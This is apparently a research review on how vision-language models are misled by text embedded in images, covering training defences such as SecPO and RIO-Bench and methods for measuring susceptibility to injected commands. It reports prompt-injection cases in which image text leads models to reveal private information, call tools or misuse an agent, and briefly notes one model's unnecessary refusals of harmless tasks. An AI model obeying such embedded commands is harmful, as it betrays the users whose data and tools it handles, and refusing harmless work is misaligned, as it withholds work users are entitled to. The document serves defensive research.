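Training on data matched for salience should stop a model from learning to judge text by its prominence, but it isn't clear that this would make models much safer. A limited search found no study that trained a VLM on such data. The closest experiments taught models when to read text and when to ignore it, with good results, but the two kinds of text always looked different. A different method trains models to follow instructions only from trusted sources. In one test, it reduced obedience to commands in images to zero, even though the training used no images.

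### A rule based on looks

Suppose a developer trains a VLM to ignore unwanted text by showing it photographs with large, bright overlays. The model might learn to ignore large overlays but still follow an instruction in a small caption. *Salience-matched data* would prevent this by making the text the model should use as prominent as the text it should ignore.

Here is an invented training set of 1,000 examples in which 90% of the prominent text should be ignored and 90% of the plain text should be used:

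| | Use | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 50 | 450 |
| Plain | 450 | 50 |

A model that ignores everything prominent and uses everything plain gets 900 of these right. In general, the accuracy of this rule is

P(prominent) × P(ignore, given prominent) + P(plain) × P(use, given plain)

which is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9 in training. If only 30% of the prominent text should be ignored after release, and only 30% of the plain text used, the accuracy falls to 0.3. Attackers can bring about such a change because they choose how their text looks. Against a command in small print, the rule fails every time.

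In a matched set, each cell would hold 250 examples, so the rule would be right half the time. To do better than chance, the model would have to use the text's source and the user's request.

A model trained on the unmatched set could still learn to judge by source and task. That rule gets all 1,000 examples right, while the rule based on appearance fails on the 100 exceptions, so training puts some pressure on the model to learn the better rule. Whether it does depends on how much easier the appearance rule is to learn and how long training continues. The risk of learning the appearance rule is greatest when there are no exceptions, because both rules then fit every example.

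A direct test would train two copies of one model on sets that differ only in these proportions. If matching helps, the copies should differ most on plain text they should ignore and prominent text they should use. (*Dyslexify*'s comparison of a skin model with an X-ray model, which suggested that text in training images matters, is far from such a test.)

### Training a model only to ignore text

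Two early defences for CLIP, both of which Joseph and colleagues describe, concentrated on the "ignore" column. PAINT, from 2022, fine-tunes CLIP on synthetic images with misleading text and then blends the new weights with the old ones:

θ = (1 − α) × θ_original + α × θ_fine-tuned

A larger α keeps more of what the model learned in fine-tuning but moves it further from the original. Defense-Prefix, from 2023, learns one extra token that goes before the object's name in each caption CLIP compares with the image, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

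Liu, Ye and colleagues re-ran Defense-Prefix on five CLIP models to compare it with their own method. On average, it raised accuracy from 55.1% to 63.6% on RTA-100 and from 51.3% to 67.8% on Disentangling, and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by only 0.1 points. The gain on Disentangling was 32 points for the smallest model and less than two for the largest. Defense-Prefix also raised accuracy by 12 points on a new set of 5,000 photographs to which an image editor had added text in seven styles, including neon signs, billboards and engraved plates.

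Matching for salience can't help when the right answer is always the object, because there is no wanted text to match. The simplest rule that succeeds is to ignore all writing. With Defense-Prefix, a developer could omit the extra token whenever the user wants the text, but something other than CLIP would have to decide when that is.

### Teaching a model when to read

Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, gave models examples of both kinds. They started from TextVQA, a collection of photographs with questions about the text in them. They used existing lists of the objects in these photographs to also ask which of four objects was present. They then added a misleading word to copies of each photograph. The resulting dataset, RIO-Bench, has four versions of every scene, with a question about either an object or text, and with or without the misleading word. It covers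 21,953 photographs for training and 3,166 for testing.

The misleading word names one of the three wrong options in questions about objects and contradicts the right answer in questions about text. The researchers kept the word away from the text the model had to read, because even people can find the question ambiguous when the two are close together.

They fine-tuned six models in two ways, each with 16,000 examples. Ignore-only training used just the questions about objects with misleading words. Balanced training used half as many of these, and an equal number of questions about text with misleading words. These are the accuracies for four of the models. The object questions have misleading words and the text questions don't:

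| Model | Object: before | Object: ignore-only | Object: balanced | Text: before | Text: ignore-only | Text: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.3% | 97.6% | 97.0% | 54.5% | 15.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.9% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 84.6% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.4% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 84.1% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 51.3% | 94.9% | 93.3% | 72.3% | 35.4% | 68.9% |

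Both kinds of training removed nearly all the errors on object questions. Ignore-only training made every model worse at reading, and LLaVA lost most of its ability to read. Balanced training avoided most of this loss. The gains from training are far larger than those from switching off attention heads in VLMs, which added at most about two points on the same benchmark.

RIO-Bench matches the scenes but not the look of the text. The text a model had to read was always part of the photographed scene, while the misleading word was always an overlay. For object questions, the overlay was in one typeface, at 24 to 32 pixels, in one of eight bright colours. For text questions, it was white with a black outline. A model could therefore do well by ignoring every overlay. If the earlier table used "overlay" in place of "prominent", the cell for overlays that should be used would be empty.

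Some of the models seem to have learned to reject the printed word instead of ignoring it. After balanced training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 98.0% of object questions correctly on clean images and 99.2% on the hardest misleading ones, where the printed word was the wrong option most similar to the right answer. Three of the other five models show the same pattern. Ignoring the word shouldn't make a model more accurate than it is on clean images. The models probably read the word and ruled that option out, since the printed word was never correct in training. If so, a truthful label could mislead them, and they might reject "apple" because the word is printed on a crate of apples.

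The researchers also tested the trained models on images from Cheng and colleagues (2024), which have misleading words printed on them. Balanced training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 73.9% to 98.0%, but LLaVA-1.5-13B's only from 48.5% to 62.5%. These words are also overlays, so high accuracy on these images doesn't show that a model relies on anything other than the text's appearance. On four tests of reading documents, charts and diagrams, Qwen's average score barely changed, from 85.1% to 84.7%.

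Another experiment shows that the language model has to learn this. When Waseda and colleagues updated only the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it did about as well as when they updated everything, with 98.5% on object questions with misleading words. When they updated only the vision encoder, it scored 62.3%, slightly less than before training. The vision encoder never receives the question, so it can't adjust to whether the user wants the text.

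### A vision encoder that receives the question

Google researchers have built a vision encoder that does receive the question (*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, Mao, Lin and Chu, June 2026). They turn a typed instruction into extra tokens and feed these into the encoder along with the image patches. They trained it on about 16.4 million examples, each pairing an ordinary photograph with a question and answer written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Training moves the encoder's output towards the encoding of the right answer, so the same photograph gets a different output for each question.

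The test for misleading text used photographs with a sticker in the middle that named the wrong category. The standard encoder, SigLIP 2, chose the right category 48.3% of the time. The new encoder, given the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?", did so 51.5% of the time. When the task was to name the word on the sticker, accuracy rose from 10.5% with the standard encoder to 39.0% with the new one. Instructing the new encoder therefore seems to work much better for making it read text than for making it ignore text.

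The three-point gain is hard to interpret. The new encoder's accuracy on ordinary photographs was 49.3% without an instruction and 68.2% with "Classify the main object", so the prompt's wording greatly affects accuracy. Mao and colleagues don't report its accuracy on clean photographs with the instruction to ignore text, which would show how many of the errors came from the stickers.

They also warn that the encoder may handle negation badly. "Ignoring text" is close to a negation, and mentioning text might even draw the encoder's attention to it. In one of their examples, the instruction asks about the fruit, and the encoder attends to an apple and ignores the "iPod" label on it. Testing both kinds of instruction on the stickers would show whether naming what to attend to works better than naming what to ignore.

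### Ranking instructions by source

In all of these experiments the text was a misleading label. For commands, developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that it follows the user and treats everything in a document or webpage as material to work on. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, describe a recent version from October. The system puts the user's request in one message and the untrusted material in another with its own label. Training then works as follows:

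1. The researchers take a request and the material that goes with it, and record the undefended model's answer.
2. They insert a second, unrelated request at the start or end of the material.
3. They train the model to prefer the recorded answer to an answer that follows the inserted request.

An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, also does this, but it keeps the trained model close to how the undefended model responds to the altered material, which is often the response the training should remove. *SecPO* instead keeps the trained model close to how the undefended model responds to the clean material.

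To see the difference, let r be the log-probability of the good answer minus that of the bad one. Both methods calculate a margin

m = β × (r_trained − r_reference)

and each example changes the model in proportion to 1 / (1 + e^m). Suppose β is 0.1 and the model being trained is undecided, so r_trained = 0. If the undefended model has r = −20 on the altered material, the earlier method gets m = 2 and a push of 0.12. If the undefended model has r = 30 on the clean material, *SecPO* gets m = −3 and a push of 0.95. These numbers are invented, but they show how the new method can push about eight times as hard on an example that would have fooled the original model.

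The researchers also trained on inserted requests that an automated search had made more effective. In a typed-text test that allowed up to 800 attempts per case, attacks succeeded in 93.7% of cases against Qwen3.6-27B trained with Meta-SecAlign. Training on these stronger requests lowered the rate to 60.9%, and adding the new method lowered it further to 13.3%.

All the training material was typed text. The team then tested the same model on commands in images, with up to 1,600 attempts per case:

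| Goal of the command | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | *SecPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal private information | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Call a tool | 96% | 77% | 0% |
| Misuse an agent called OpenClaw | 80% | 92% | 0% |

Typed text reaches a model without any size, colour or contrast, so this training couldn't have taught Qwen to judge commands by those features. The result is evidence that models don't need training on salience-matched images to resist commands in images. However, it comes from one model, and the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning.

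The training seems to change obedience without affecting whether the model notices or reads the text. Qwen's accuracy on ordinary questions about documents was 95.2%, compared with 96.0% before. In the invoice example, the chances of noticing, reading and then obeying the hidden line were 0.9, 0.95 and 0.2. If training lowered the last number to 0.01, the overall chance of obeying would be

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0086

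and making the line impossible to miss would raise it only to 0.0095. If a model almost never obeys untrusted text that it has read, the text's prominence matters very little.

A model that rarely obeys commands in images doesn't necessarily rank instructions by source. In tests by Liu, Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-nano never obeyed commands in images to add a marker or change the format, but it obeyed the same commands more than 72% of the time when they were typed. Claude Haiku also never obeyed the commands in images, and it obeyed the typed ones less than 6% of the time. GPT-5-nano's resistance apparently depended on the text being in an image, so transcribing the text could remove that resistance.

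Training by source also has limits. The system must know which material to label as untrusted, and it gives a whole image one label. That suits the invoice, but not a form with printed directions that the user wants the model to follow. Chen, Peng and colleagues say that getting a model to follow instructions in untrusted material only when they fit the user's request is an open problem. In a large test of agents, their model still obeyed typed commands in 7.6% of cases. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks, it also completed the user's task, and the commands often appeared to be necessary steps in that task. Matching the look of the text wouldn't help in such cases, because the problem is how plausible the command is.

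The large developers keep the details of their training against such attacks private, so outsiders must judge it mainly by its results. When Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without added defences, commands embedded in images still often succeeded. The *SecPO* paper also reports a drawback in some models built for security. In one test of agents, Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. The researchers attribute much of Opus's lower score to unnecessary refusals.

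### What matching could get wrong

The appearance of text can be a useful cue, because banners and pop-ups are often irrelevant to what a user wants. A model that has learned to disregard appearance can't use that cue. Suppose a piece of text is prominent, and its source and the user's request make it twice as likely to be wanted as unwanted. If prominence is nine times as common in unwanted text as in wanted text, as in the first table, the odds are 9 to 2 that the text is unwanted, a probability of 82%. A model trained on matched data would put that probability at 33% and use the text.

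This is a good argument for keeping the cue when the unwanted text is ordinary clutter. It is much weaker for attacks, because an attacker can make text look like anything, including the surrounding text. Attackers usually have less control over whether their text arrives in the user's message or in a downloaded document. A developer could therefore let appearance influence which product an agent examines first, but not whether the agent follows a command.

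Visual framing can help even against attacks, as Zhang and colleagues' mock search page did for some models. But that frame was a reliable cue because the defender chose it, and colour isn't reliable when an attacker chooses it.

Developers would also have to choose which features to match, and might choose the wrong ones. They could equalise size, colour and contrast and still leave overlays with sharper edges than photographed text. *Reading ≠ Seeing* notes that the standard tests of reading don't measure whether models perceive how text looks, so those tests offer little help in choosing. *Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma, 2025) addresses a related question, whether models respond to a word's meaning or its visual form. It uses some pairs of words that mean the same but look different, and others that look alike but differ in meaning. Similar pairs could show which differences in appearance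 a model responds to before developers choose what to match.

To check a finished training set, researchers could also crop out each piece of text, scramble its letters and train a small classifier to tell wanted from unwanted text by appearance alone. If the classifier does better than chance on new examples, the set still contains a visual cue that a VLM could learn.

Lu and colleagues' edits to misleading text suggest that its meaning matters more than its appearance. If so, even training data perfectly matched for salience might not reduce susceptibility much. But they edited images shown to models that were already trained, so their results don't show what different training data would do.

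The last difficulty is that features occur together in real images. Headings are large, short and near the top, while legal terms are small, long and near the bottom. Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the background, land or water, can indicate the kind of bird, has the same problem. Developers could break these links by creating pages with legal terms in large type and headings in small type, but a model might learn less from pages that rarely occur in practice.

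They could instead keep natural images and give more weight to the rare combinations. In the first table, this means counting each of the 100 exceptions nine times. The weighted cells are then equal, but a few examples have a great deal of influence. A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,800² / 9,000 = 360

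so the 1,000 examples would be worth about as much as 360 equally weighted ones.

Varying the designs is easier than matching them. *WARD* (2026), which describes a defence for web agents, uses training pop-ups that differ in design, placement and layout from those in one of its tests. But variety doesn't guarantee balance. A model trained on a hundred styles of pop-up could still learn to ignore every pop-up, including one that asks the user to confirm a payment.

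## How can susceptibility be measured without fitting to particular designs?

A good test would keep the embedded text identical, change only its surroundings, and check the results on image styles that were not used to build the test. Most experiments so far have changed the text itself and used one or two styles. A good test would also need a score for salience, a separate measure of legibility, and often more trials than researchers have run.

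### Scoring how much text stands out

Researchers could track people's eyes or compute a human saliency map, but these methods measure what attracts people. Models make no eye movements, and their attention only loosely resembles human gaze. Simple measurements, such as contrast with the background, size and distance from the centre, are easy to reproduce, but researchers must decide how to weight them. A salient-object detector, a program that finds the parts of an image that stand out, combines many visual features into one score.

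In *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a salience detector to study how often websites make the button for accepting cookies more prominent than the others. The detector, DeepRare, scores each pixel from 0 to 255 according to how rare its visual features are within the image. They avoided detectors trained on human attention because these tend to learn which objects people usually look at, such as other people, instead of which colours and shapes stand out.

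The researchers drew a box around each button and combined the average and highest pixel scores inside it. On the Washington Post's banner, the average was 161.6 for "accept", 160.9 for "reject" and 84.5 for "manage settings". To avoid reading meaning into gaps as small as 0.7, they averaged the scores over slightly altered copies of each screenshot and ignored differences below 7%. They based this threshold on the smallest differences people can perceive, which range from 1.6% for contrast to 6.8% for angular size. By this measure, the accept button stood out most on 38% of 894 banners that complied with privacy rules. The figure was 27% with an older method based only on contrast.

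They then used a regression on 1,621 banners to find out which features went with a high score. It compares buttons on the same website and holds the other features constant. The scores run from 0 to 1, and "SD" means a standard deviation:

| Feature of the button | Change in salience score |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the banner, 1 SD higher | +0.105 |
| Distance from the centre of the page, 1 SD greater | −0.084 |
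| Distance from the centre of the banner, 1 SD greater | +0.022 |
| Brightness, 1 SD higher | −0.010 |
| Size, 1 SD larger | +0.007 |
| In an upper corner of the banner | −0.157 |
| Formatted as a link | −0.074 |

The full regression explained 83.5% of the variation in scores, but knowing only which website a button came from explained 51.8%. The features therefore explained

(83.5 − 51.8) / (100 − 51.8) ≈ 66%

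of the variation within websites. Brightness and contrast alone explained about 52% of it. A researcher without a detector could get a fair approximation from these two measurements.

The coefficients describe how DeepRare scores buttons. Grossman and colleagues didn't measure where visitors looked or what they clicked. The effect of size may also be larger than its coefficient, since links and corner buttons are often small and the regression counts those features separately.

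No score of this kind is certain to suit a particular VLM. In Chen and colleagues' tests, lowering the contrast eventually stopped Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 from following embedded instructions but hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro. Researchers should therefore choose a score in advance and test whether it predicts when each model follows such instructions. The embedding distance that Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed is a poor candidate because it mostly tracks whether text is readable.

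An occlusion test measures the model directly by covering the text, asking the same question again and checking whether the answer changes. It needs a control, since any edit might disturb the model. In their study of images that contradict expectations, Vankadaru and DuTell edited an equal area elsewhere in the image. They also cut out the unexpected object and pasted it back at its original size, which left the models' preferences unchanged. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, they cropped the images instead. These models kept the image's answer in 83 to 91% of cases when the crop contained the important object, and in 30 to 51% when it was a random crop of the same size.

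Occlusion measures influence, which isn't the same as salience. Covering a command may change the model's answer because of what the command says. Using the result as a salience score would be circular, since text would count as salient because the model had followed it. One solution is to replace the command with neutral words in the same typeface, size and position, then cover those words and measure how much the model's description of the image changes.

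### Measuring legibility separately

Researchers should also give the model every image in a separate conversation and ask it to transcribe the text. It helps to ask in two ways. A request to copy the last line of the page tests legibility, because it tells the model where to look. A request for all the text on the page also tests whether the model finds the line. If a model copies the line correctly 95% of the time when told where it is and 80% of the time when asked for everything, it finds the line in about

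0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 84%

of trials. It may still notice the line less often when the user asks only for the invoice total.

*Which Source Wins?* shows how to use a separate measure of legibility. Its authors degraded either an image or a typed passage in steps while the other source stayed clean. They recorded how much accuracy each model lost when it had only the degraded source, and how far its preference moved towards the clean source when it had both. They fitted a line to these results for each kind of degradation. Its slope, b, is the shift in preference per unit of lost accuracy. They then compared

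D = b_text − b_image

Suppose that blurring the image lowers the model's accuracy by 40% and shifts its preference by 1.2, while corrupting the passage lowers accuracy by 20% and shifts preference by 0.8. Blur has the larger total effect, but the slopes are 1.2 / 0.4 = 3 for the image and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for the passage. The model's preference therefore shifts more for an equal loss of legibility in the passage. The same method could show whether faint embedded text loses more influence than we would expect from how much harder it is to read.

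Researchers also need to measure size and blur in the image that the model receives, after any resizing. Measuring them in the original image instead can reverse a study's conclusion. For three models that shrink every picture, Vankadaru and DuTell estimated the effect of clarity at between −0.01 and 0.07 when they applied blur and noise to the original pictures, and between 0.31 and 0.33 when they applied them after resizing.

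### Same text, different surroundings

Researchers can separate prominence from legibility by keeping the text's pixels unchanged and varying its surroundings. A red label stands out among grey shapes and blends in among red ones, but its letters are identical in both images.

Both versions of the image need the same dimensions so that the model resizes them equally, and the text has to stay in the same place. In a model such as Muse Glimmer, where one token covers 28 by 28 pixels, an empty margin of 28 pixels around the label prevents any token from covering both the letters and the surrounding shapes. The margin should also reduce crowding. Saving the images in a lossless format keeps the shapes from altering the letters. Researchers still need to check the model's transcription of the text in every version, because the encoder's later layers mix information from across the image.

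Colour can also carry meaning, since a red label may look like a warning. A design with two label colours and two sets of shapes separates the effect of colour from that of standing out. Here are some invented obedience rates:

| | Among grey shapes | Among red shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Red label | 26% | 18% |
| Grey label | 10% | 14% |

The label has a unique colour in two of these versions, where the average is (26 + 14) / 2 = 20%. It matches the shapes in the other two, where the average is (18 + 10) / 2 = 14%. Standing out therefore adds six percentage points. The red label also has a higher average than the grey one, 22% against 12%, because of its contrast with the page or what its colour suggests. If the experiment had used only grey shapes, the gap between the labels would have been 16 points, and researchers might have attributed all of it to salience.

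If a model's obedience depended only on what the text says and how legible it is, the six-point difference should disappear. The shapes should contain no writing or familiar symbols, because a logo or search box can change what kind of text the label seems to be.

Researchers would then repeat the four versions with different wordings, positions and tasks. Six wordings, three positions and four tasks would give

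4 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 288

combinations. This shows whether an effect of salience holds in general or only for, say, one command at the top of an invoice.

### Harmless text, wanted text and no text

A model that ignored all writing in images would get a perfect score on a test that contained only unwanted commands. The test therefore also needs images with text the user wants the model to use, such as a form with printed directions. RIO-Bench already does this for misleading words. Replacing the command with harmless text of the same length, such as a slogan, shows whether the command itself affects the model or whether any extra writing would distract it.

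Images without added text show how often the model would have given the attacker's chosen answer anyway. Burbano and colleagues measured this in their 2025 tests of misleading signs. On driving images that they hadn't used to design the signs, InternVL2.5 8B gave the chosen answer 51.3% of the time with a sign and 33.1% without one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 81.9% and 2.1%. If a sign never turns a model away from the chosen answer, the share of other answers that it changed is

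(0.513 − 0.331) / (1 − 0.331) ≈ 0.27

for InternVL2.5 and about 0.82 for GPT-4o. The reported success rates make GPT-4o look 1.6 times as susceptible as InternVL2.5, but after this correction it looks three times as susceptible.

Counting only successes and failures can hide whether a model followed the command while also doing the user's task, refused to answer, or produced something unrelated. *Which Source Wins?* excludes answers that match neither source from its preference estimates and reports how many there were, because degrading a source can also make answers harder to classify. Researchers could likewise record how a model responded to an embedded command separately from whether it completed the user's task.

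### Threshold, slope and ceiling

A *psychometric curve* shows how often an observer gives a certain response as a stimulus gets stronger. Researchers could use one to relate obedience to letter height. A common version is

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − κ) / (1 + e^(−(x − α)/β))

Here x is the letter height or another property of the text. The floor, γ, is how often the model gives the target answer when the text has no effect. The ceiling, 1 − κ, is how often it does so when the text is as large as it needs to be. The threshold, α, is the height at which the curve is halfway between floor and ceiling. A smaller β makes the curve steeper. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) describes γ and κ as lapse rates, because in perception experiments they represent errors that occur even when the right answer is obvious. For embedded commands, κ mostly represents cases where the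 model can read the command but doesn't follow it, which is desirable.

The font-size results of Balakrishnan and colleagues show the difference between a threshold and a ceiling. If the floor is zero and each model's ceiling is its average compliance rate for large type, a curve through the rates at 6 and 8 pixels puts the threshold at about 6.7 pixels for Mistral-Large-3, whose ceiling is 74%, and about 7.8 pixels for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ceiling is 18%. The two models need type of similar size, but they differ greatly in how often they comply once they can read it. A single average over all sizes would not separate the threshold from the ceiling.

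Thresholds can depend on how the experimenter phrases the question. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed eight open models patches of visual noise at 160 levels of contrast and asked whether the patches contained a pattern. They worded the question 25 ways, for example replacing "pattern" with "texture". Answers about the same images often changed with the wording, especially for the InternVL2.5 models. LLaVA-1.5-7B was more consistent.

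They fitted a Weibull curve,

P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

and defined the threshold as the contrast c at which P(c) is 50%. This curve always starts at 0% and approaches 100%. That may suit a question about whether a pattern is visible, but it would be wrong for commands that a model obeys at most 18% of the time. The fitted curve would keep rising beyond the largest text in the test and put the threshold at a size that nobody had tried. Researchers should also not force a rising curve onto results that go up and down, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's did when the type size changed.

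### A model for varied designs and wordings

The curve describes one property of the text at a time. To estimate the effect of salience across a varied test, researchers can fit a logistic model with *random effects*:

logit P(obey) = β₀ + (β₁ + b_f) × S + β₂ × L + u_f + w_v + i_k

S is the salience score, L is legibility measured by transcription, and β₁ and β₂ are their average effects. Similar terms can represent position and task. The indices f, v and k stand for the design family, the wording and the base image. The random effects u_f, w_v and i_k let some families, wordings and images produce more obedience than others, whatever their salience. The term b_f lets the effect of salience differ between families. The model treats the tested families as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies.

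Suppose β₁ is 0.5 per standard deviation of salience, and a model obeys 20% of the time, so its odds of obeying are 0.25. Raising salience by one standard deviation multiplies those odds by e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, which raises the rate to about 29%. But if the effect varies between families with a standard deviation of 0.6, it will be negative in about one family in five, and the average effect would be a poor guide for someone who cares only about road signs.

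More trials don't solve this problem if they all come from the same few families. The uncertainty in β₁ that comes from differences between J families is

0.6 / √J

which is about 0.35 for three families. Even with unlimited trials, an estimate of 0.5 would then have a margin of error of about 0.7 (and more if the researchers also had to estimate the 0.6), so they couldn't tell whether salience usually helps an attack or hinders it. With 12 families, the margin falls to about 0.34.

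### Holding out whole design families

A test can also be misleading if its images look like those used for development. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a detector of typed attacks that was 100% accurate on randomly held-back examples, which came from the same templates as its training examples. When three types of attack were left out of training and made up most of the test, accuracy fell to 75.5%, with a margin of 3.3 points.

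Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained attack detectors on the internal activity of language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Their scores are given as AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset after leaving it out of training. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy, so the detectors could do well by learning, for example, that prompts formatted like office emails are harmless. Several standard remedies, including giving rare examples more weight, didn't close the gap between the two AUCs.

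The equivalent for embedded instructions is to leave out one design family at a time. Researchers would fit a predictive model to street signs, documents, handwritten notes and packaging, then use it to predict whether an AI model will follow instructions in pop-up windows. They would repeat this for every family and report each result, because an average can hide a serious failure. It would have done so in Fomin's study, where accuracy fell by between 1 and 25 percentage points on individual datasets. The families also have to differ in more than colour, since leaving out blue pop-ups is a weak test if green ones remain.

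Experiments by Burbano and colleagues show that signs tuned too closely to particular images can fail on new ones. In the task where GPT-4o chooses a roof for a drone to land on, signs tuned to one scene succeeded 84.4% of the time on that scene but only 48.4% on new scenes. Signs tuned to work across many scenes succeeded 72.8% of the time on those scenes and 71.4% on new ones. Testing only on the original scenes would have favored the signs tuned to one scene, even though they succeeded less often on new scenes.

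Tuning across scenes didn't always prevent a drop on new images. With InternVL2.5, the rate for signs in the police-car task fell from 92.5% on the original images to 66.5% on new ones. The new images showed the same kinds of scene and sign, so even a rate that held steady at 71% doesn't show how well the results would carry over to a different family of designs.

### Photographs and synthetic copies

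Adding text to images by computer takes much less work than photographing real signs and notes. The sticky-note dataset SCAM can be used to check directly whether the two methods give the same results. Westerhoff and colleagues made two edited versions of each photograph, one with the handwriting covered and one with the same word added back by computer in a standard typeface and the original ink colour. The object, lighting and background stay the same, so they can't explain differences in results between the versions.

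Across 99 image encoders, most of them similar to CLIP, handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and printed text by 36. For full VLMs, the direction varied:

| Model | Accuracy with handwriting | Accuracy with printed text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.7% | 87.1% |
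| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests are a reliable substitute for real ones. This seems right for broad comparisons, since both kinds of test separate GPT-4o and Claude from the weaker models. But Gemma 3 12B looks much worse with handwriting than with print, and it changes places with LLaVA at the bottom of the table.

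The handwritten and printed versions agree less well on individual images. On average across the 12 full VLMs, handwriting misled the model on 325 images and printed text on 297, but printed text didn't mislead it on 124 of the 325 images where handwriting did (38%). For the encoders, the corresponding figure was 18 of 359 (5%). Some of the disagreement may be random variation in the VLMs' answers, and running the same photographs twice would show how much. Until someone does that, a synthetic copy isn't a safe way to predict whether a particular real sign will mislead a VLM.

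SCAM also shows that a large number of images doesn't guarantee variety. It has 660 kinds of object, 206 words or phrases and photographs by nine people, but all the writing is on sticky notes, so it covers only one design family. Accuracy fell as the notes took up more of the picture. Larger notes probably also have larger letters, so this trend can't show whether prominence or legibility caused the fall.

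### Why fixed tests understate a determined attacker

A fixed set of images is suitable for comparing renderings, because every model is tested on the same ones. But it is a poor guide to security, because a real attacker can keep trying until something works. In tests of AI agents by CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards agency NIST, the late-2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor. The success rate rose dramatically when the testers developed new attacks for the upgraded model.

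Simply repeating an attack also helps, because a model's answers vary. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. But attempts are rarely independent. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeated attempts raised the average success rate in the US government's tests from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, two attempts would have raised the rate to 82%. If the testers made more than two attempts, some attacks must have worked almost every time and others almost never.

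Researchers should report two results. The average over a fixed set of varied designs shows how appearance affects obedience. The success rate after a search, reported with the number of attempts allowed, shows how well the model resists an attacker. To compare large and small text under attack, researchers need to run an equally long search for each size.

### How many trials are enough?

For n independent trials with a success rate p, the usual 95% margin of error is

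1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model follows the embedded instruction in 30% of 50 trials, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.127, or about 13 percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be 20% or 40%.

Telling two rates apart takes more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, each condition needs about

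n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. For rates of 20% and 30%, that is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290.

Showing both renderings on the same base images can reduce this number. Suppose that the model follows only the more prominent text on 15% of images, follows only the less prominent text on 5%, and responds the same way to both on the rest. The difference is still ten points, but about 155 images, each shown with both renderings, would be enough. This is another advantage of changing only the surroundings of a fixed piece of text.

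Running the same image many times helps much less. If each image has m trials and ρ is the correlation between results for the same image, then n trials are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ten images, 29 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, 290 trials are worth 290 / 15 ≈ 19. Vankadaru and DuTell allowed for this by calculating their margins of error across images instead of individual trials.

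Testing many designs increases the risk of false positives. The web-agent experiment by Yu and colleagues tested 48 styles on five websites with four agents, giving up to 960 comparisons. If no style had any effect, 960 tests at the 5% level would still produce about 960 × 0.05 = 48 false positives. Dividing the significance level by 960 would make even one false positive unlikely, but detecting the difference between 20% and 30% would then take about 880 trials per condition instead of 290.

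It usually takes less work to choose a few comparisons before running the experiment. Vankadaru and DuTell specified 19 tests in advance and reported all the results. Two succeeded on every model, seven failed, seven gave mixed results and three could not be completed. If they had chosen models and settings afterwards, they could probably have found a few where even their failed prediction about sharpening and contrast seemed to hold.
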